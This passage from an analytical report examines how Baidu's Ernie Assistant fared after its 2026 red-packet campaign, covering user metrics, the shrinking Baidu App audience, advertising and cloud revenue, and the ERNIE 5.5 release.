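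Baidu's lack of a shopping network probably mattered more, since Alibaba's vouchers gave people an immediate reason to type a request to Qwen. Baidu could have paid for vouchers through a partner, but the partner would have kept the customer's order and payment details and probably much of the lasting benefit.

Baidu also had no messaging app through which users could share its offer with friends. DoNews reported on 4 February that WeChat had blocked Ernie Assistant's red-packet links for inducing people to share them. WeChat blocked Yuanbao's links the same day, so Baidu's links could spread freely there for at most nine days. Despite the block, Yuanbao's daily audience rose to a peak 12 days later. On New Year's Eve Tencent let people use Yuanbao to make red-packet covers and greetings and post them on WeChat, promotion that Baidu could not easily match.

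Yuanbao's collapse after the holiday showed that a messaging network brings in users quickly but doesn't give them a reason to stay. Baidu has no such network, which helps explain Ernie's low peak but is a weaker explanation for why the standalone app lost users the following week.

The standalone app's audience was small most likely because Baidu had chosen to promote a chatbot inside search instead. Cheng had described this strategy before the holiday, so Baidu did not invent it afterwards to excuse the numbers.

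But Baidu had not given up on the standalone Ernie app. It ran red packets there too, according to Wallstreetcn, and added ERNIE 5.0 to the app four days before the campaign began. In early March it closed Tizi AI, an ad-free search app it had launched six months earlier, and moved its functions to the Ernie app, DoNews reported. Baidu may have preferred the search button partly because its standalone app had fallen far behind.

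People may also have liked the other assistants more. John Choi, an analyst at the brokerage Daiwa, told clients that a company's network of services and the performance of its models would both affect whether users stayed. Diandian Data credits ByteDance's new video model, Seedance 2.0, with keeping Doubao's downloads high after the gala. Baidu also had a new model that winter, but its standalone app still lost users while the company was paying people to try it.

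## Ernie after the handouts, March to December 2026

On 26 February 2026, two weeks before the red-packet campaign ended, Bank of America analyst Miranda Zhuang asked Baidu's executives how they saw the holiday competition in consumer AI and what set Ernie Assistant apart. Rong Luo, who runs the division that includes the Baidu App, replied that some competitors had adopted "very aggressive market strategies" to gain users quickly, according to Statementdog. He said Baidu would stick to improving its existing products around what users actually needed.

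Luo didn't mention that Baidu was also paying people to use its assistant. The contrast was fair in terms of scale, since Morgan Stanley thought Alibaba had spent at least ten times Baidu's pool. But an investor who had missed the news could have left the call thinking Baidu hadn't run a giveaway at all.

He also did not mention the fourfold growth that Baidu had announced 16 days earlier. Instead, he cited December's figure of more than 200 million monthly users, which predates the campaign.

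Luo based his case for Ernie Assistant on what people could do with it. Baidu had connected it to nearly 100 more services that quarter, especially in health care, travel, education and e-commerce. He said the value of goods sold through the shopping connection had grown strongly since the previous quarter, but gave no sum.

He described the standalone Ernie app differently, as a "platform for innovation and experimentation". Its image and video features had caught on with young people, and Baidu had recently added tools for office work. The description was convenient for an app with a few million weekly users, because an experimental app doesn't need tens of millions. It also fit Baidu's decision, days later, to fold Tizi AI's search functions into the app.

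In March, Baidu launched another product for office work, DuMate, an agent that carries out long tasks across a user's files and programs. Li described DuMate to analysts on calls in May and August, and nobody on either call mentioned the standalone Ernie app.

### From monthly users to daily users

Baidu's first results to cover the holiday came out on 18 May. Li said that Ernie Assistant's daily users in March had nearly doubled from a year earlier, and that daily conversation rounds had more than tripled, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said next-day retention had also "improved meaningfully" but gave no rate.

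In February Baidu had published a monthly user total, but in May it gave only the growth in daily users. Although daily use is the better test of a habit, Baidu left out the starting figure, as it had with the fourfold claim, so it is unclear whether the assistant had more or fewer than 202 million monthly users in March.

Doubling daily users also sounds much less impressive than quadrupling monthly users, though both claims can be true. Suppose Ernie Assistant had 50 million monthly and 10 million daily users a year earlier. If monthly users quadrupled to 200 million and daily users doubled to 20 million, the share of monthly users who open the assistant on a given day would have halved, from 20% to 10%. A giveaway could easily have that effect by bringing in many people who open the assistant only once or twice.

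The gap could arise simply because the two claims cover different months. Chinese interest in chatbots was growing fast in early 2025, after DeepSeek's release, so March 2025 may have set a higher baseline than February. Some of the people who came for the red packets may also have left by March 2026.

The conversation figure is more encouraging for Baidu. If total rounds more than tripled while daily users slightly less than doubled, the average daily user was having at least 50% more exchanges than a year before, which would be unlikely if the new users were only tapping a button by accident.

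The campaign ran for the first 12 days of March, though, and its tasks would have increased the number of exchanges. Next-day retention is especially suspect because daily draws and card sets directly rewarded users for coming back the next day.

June, three months after the last red packet, is the first month for which Baidu gave figures free of this problem. Li said on the August call, which Stock Alarm transcribed, that Ernie Assistant's daily users in June were 83% higher than a year earlier and that conversation rounds had again more than tripled. The average daily user was therefore having at least 60% more exchanges than in June 2025.

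The assistant may have had more daily users in June than in March, even though growth slowed from "nearly doubled" to 83%, because each figure is a comparison with the same month of 2025. If daily users had exactly doubled in March, the June total would still have been higher than March's as long as daily use had grown by more than about 9% between March and June 2025. This is quite possible, since Baidu was promoting the assistant heavily then.

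Ernie Assistant's daily user count probably did not collapse in the spring. It could have halved between March and June 2026 only if it had also fallen by about 45% over the same months of 2025. But Yuanbao lost most of its holiday audience within days, and neither of Baidu's comparisons would show a similar fall in Ernie Assistant's audience in late February.

Red packets may account for only part of the 83%, because the comparison starts in June 2025, just before Baidu completed its big search redesign, and so includes nearly all of the redesign's effect. According to Baidu, the share of its mobile search result pages containing AI-generated material rose from 35% in April to slightly over half at the end of June and 64% by July.

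Baidu also integrated the assistant more closely with search in the second quarter of 2026, letting people go from an answer on the results page into a conversation. Anyone who arrived that way would add to the assistant's user numbers even though the campaign had not brought them in. Because the opening turnout was so small, the search changes seem a likelier source of most of the growth than the campaign.

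### The shrinking search app

While the assistant grew, the app that houses it lost users in every quarter of the following series.

| Month | Baidu App monthly users | Change over three months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 735 million | |
| September 2025 | 708 million | −27 million |
| December 2025 | 679 million | −29 million |
| March 2026 | 655 million | −24 million |
| June 2026 | 644 million | −11 million |
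| September 2026 | 604 million | −40 million |

The March and June figures come from Baidu's first-quarter and second-quarter results (2026). For September, 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) reports a fall of about 104 million, or 14.7%, from a year earlier.

The series shows that the decline in late 2025 was not just seasonal. The app gained 56 million users in the first half of 2025, reaching 735 million by June, but lost 35 million in the first half of 2026.

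The campaign didn't cause Ernie's decline, which began at least six months earlier, and there is little sign that it slowed the decline. The app lost 24 million users in the quarter when Baidu was handing out money, slightly fewer than in either of the two previous quarters, but the smallest loss came in the spring, when most or all of the campaign was over. The campaign may have helped modestly, since these differences are small and there is no way to know how the app would have done over the holiday without it.

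凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) compares the September figure, rounded to 600 million, with a forecast of 700 million. The shortfall is a poor measure of how surprising the result was, because the forecast averaged only two estimates and the app needed to gain more than 50 million users in three months to meet it.

Before the holiday it was only a possibility that Ernie Assistant could grow inside a shrinking app. By June it had happened. The assistant's daily users were up 83% on the year while the app's monthly users were down 12%, so the number of people using the assistant each day had roughly doubled relative to the app's audience. (Some of them were on computers, which makes the ratio approximate.)

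This kind of growth is limited by the number of people who use the Baidu App. By September the app had 75 million fewer users than just before the campaign, a loss equal to more than a third of Ernie Assistant's December audience. To keep 202 million monthly users, the assistant would have needed about 33% of the app's users instead of 30%. That is not hard with a well-placed button, but it gets harder as the app loses more users.

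In August, Luo told analysts that chatbots were becoming more popular, people were changing how they looked for information, and competition for their time had intensified. He was explaining the weakness of Baidu's advertising, but the same pressures would also reduce visits to a search app.

Baidu may have contributed to the decline by spending less on attracting users. Its selling, general and administrative expenses fell 23% year on year in the second quarter, partly because it cut "channel spending", which usually means payments to partners such as phone makers and app stores to promote a company's products. If Baidu had just concluded that paying for users was worth the money, it would probably have increased this spending. But it might equally have been saving money wherever it could while its advertising revenue fell.

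Among the rivals, Tencent seems to have been the most disappointed, judging by its cut to Yuanbao's budget. Doubao was in a much stronger position. Until the autumn it had more users than Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app and one of the country's most popular entertainment apps. Hongguo then overtook it for the first time, according to 龚, but Hongguo was growing fast, so Doubao had not necessarily lost users.

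### No line for the red packets

Haijian He did not say how much the red packets cost when he went through the quarter's expenses in May 2026, although his predecessor had done so in 2019. The campaign is also absent from the operational highlights in Baidu's release.

Spending on the campaign can be checked only roughly against Baidu's accounts. Selling, general and administrative expenses were 4.9 billion yuan in the first quarter, down 34% from the previous quarter and 17% from a year earlier. If Baidu paid out the full 500 million yuan and recorded it all under those expenses, the red packets made up about a tenth of the total. Baidu attributed the drop from the previous quarter mainly to lower expected credit losses (money it thinks customers may fail to pay) and lower staff costs.

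Because of those savings, the quarter's expenses don't show how much of the 500 million yuan Baidu paid out. They were 2.5 billion yuan lower than the previous quarter's, a drop five times the size of the whole pool. Companies may also deduct some payments to customers from revenue, in which case the red packets would not appear among these expenses.

### Advertising falls and cloud computing grows

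Baidu had hoped Ernie would help it keep an audience for its advertising, but the 2026 revenue figures show little sign of that so far. In the table, percentages are changes from the same quarter of 2025, and AI-native marketing revenue appears to be part of the advertising total.

| Quarter of 2026 | Online advertising, billion yuan | AI-native marketing, billion yuan | AI cloud infrastructure, billion yuan |
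|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.6 (−22%) | 2.3 (+36%) | 8.8 (+79%) |
| Second | 13.1 (−19%) | 2.6 (0%) | 7.3 (+50%) |
| Third | 11.9 (−22%) | 2.4 (−15%) | 8.2 (+94%) |

Baidu's advertising revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 9.9 billion yuan lower than a year earlier, a fall almost 20 times the size of the red-packet pool. AI-native marketing grew 262% in the third quarter of 2025, and Baidu called it a second growth curve, but a year later it was shrinking. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 0.2 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. Even if Ernie produced all of that increase, the increase would not have covered the campaign's full 500 million yuan.

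中国商报 reports that Baidu attributes the third-quarter fall to changing competition and to its decision to put the user's experience of AI search ahead of short-term revenue. Luo gave a similar explanation to analysts in August, saying that Baidu was "deliberately holding back" on making money from AI search and that advertising would stay under pressure for the rest of the year. This is plausible, since heavy advertising would probably drive users away from a new chatbot, but it cannot be tested until Baidu tries to earn more from AI search.

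In the third quarter, Baidu's revenue from AI cloud infrastructure, which is mostly computing power and related services for businesses, rose by about 4 billion yuan from a year earlier, more than offsetting a fall of about 3.4 billion in advertising revenue. That increase was about eight times the 500 million yuan Baidu had offered Ernie's users, though cloud infrastructure revenue had dropped 17% between the first and second quarters.

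According to an article in Caixin's promotional section, which presents Baidu's own case, the cloud increase was bigger than the 3.6 billion yuan increase for the whole AI-powered business. The rest of that business, including AI applications and AI-native marketing, must therefore have shrunk slightly. Baidu's three largest customers for rented AI chips all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, one of them for six times as long as before, according to the same article.

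Baidu's cloud business can also profit when customers choose other companies' models, because its Qianfan platform sells access to both ERNIE and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers. Revenue from outside customers' use of these models in the third quarter was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, though Baidu's head of cloud, Dou Shen, had said in August that this kind of business was a relatively small part of the total. In November Baidu added a marketplace for models, and it said more than 1,000 customers joined on the first day.

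### Agents and ERNIE 5.5

Li had told analysts in May that he thought the most valuable AI applications were search, computer-generated presenters, a tool for building apps from plain-language instructions (Miaoda) and an agent that solves operating problems for businesses (Famou). Search would earn its money mainly from advertising, and the other three from subscriptions or usage fees. He did not list Ernie Assistant separately, presumably because he counts it as part of search.

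At Baidu's annual conference on 12 November he spoke largely to managers. Companies had complained to him that their spending on AI kept rising while revenue and profit did not, and he urged them to reorganise their work around AI agents. Baidu cited itself as an example, with 37,000 agents in daily use internally, up from 5,000 a year earlier.

Baidu is still pursuing consumers. DoNews reporter 杨 (2026) writes in *百度Q3财报* that Kuku, a product from the teams behind Baidu's document library and online storage service, has 50 million monthly users worldwide. Those services already had subscribers and files to work on, which gave their users a reason to return, while Ernie had to create one.

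In May Baidu released ERNIE 5.1, which ranked first among Chinese models on the text leaderboard of LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. But by August, Li was promising to bring ERNIE "back into the top tier", implicitly conceding that it had dropped out. He spoke of trial and error along the way and said that Baidu had recently hired leading researchers.

The next model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, followed in November. Baidu built it for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks. It has 280 billion parameters, less than an eighth as many as ERNIE 5.0, and smaller models are generally cheaper to run. Baidu also used an automated research system to speed the model up. Engineers set the goal and decided which code the system could change. The system then proposed and tested changes, and recorded those that failed. In one test on Baidu's own chips, the best version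 produced text about 6.2 times as fast as the starting version. The system dropped a change that made the model 14% slower.

Baidu released two more specialised models at the same time. One produces detailed facial expressions for video. The other has a Chinese name that means roughly "lightning deep thinking". It matters more for Ernie Assistant's future because Baidu first built it for its search engine, where a model has to understand complicated questions, use outside tools and answer a very large number of people quickly. Baidu has since opened it to other companies through Qianfan.
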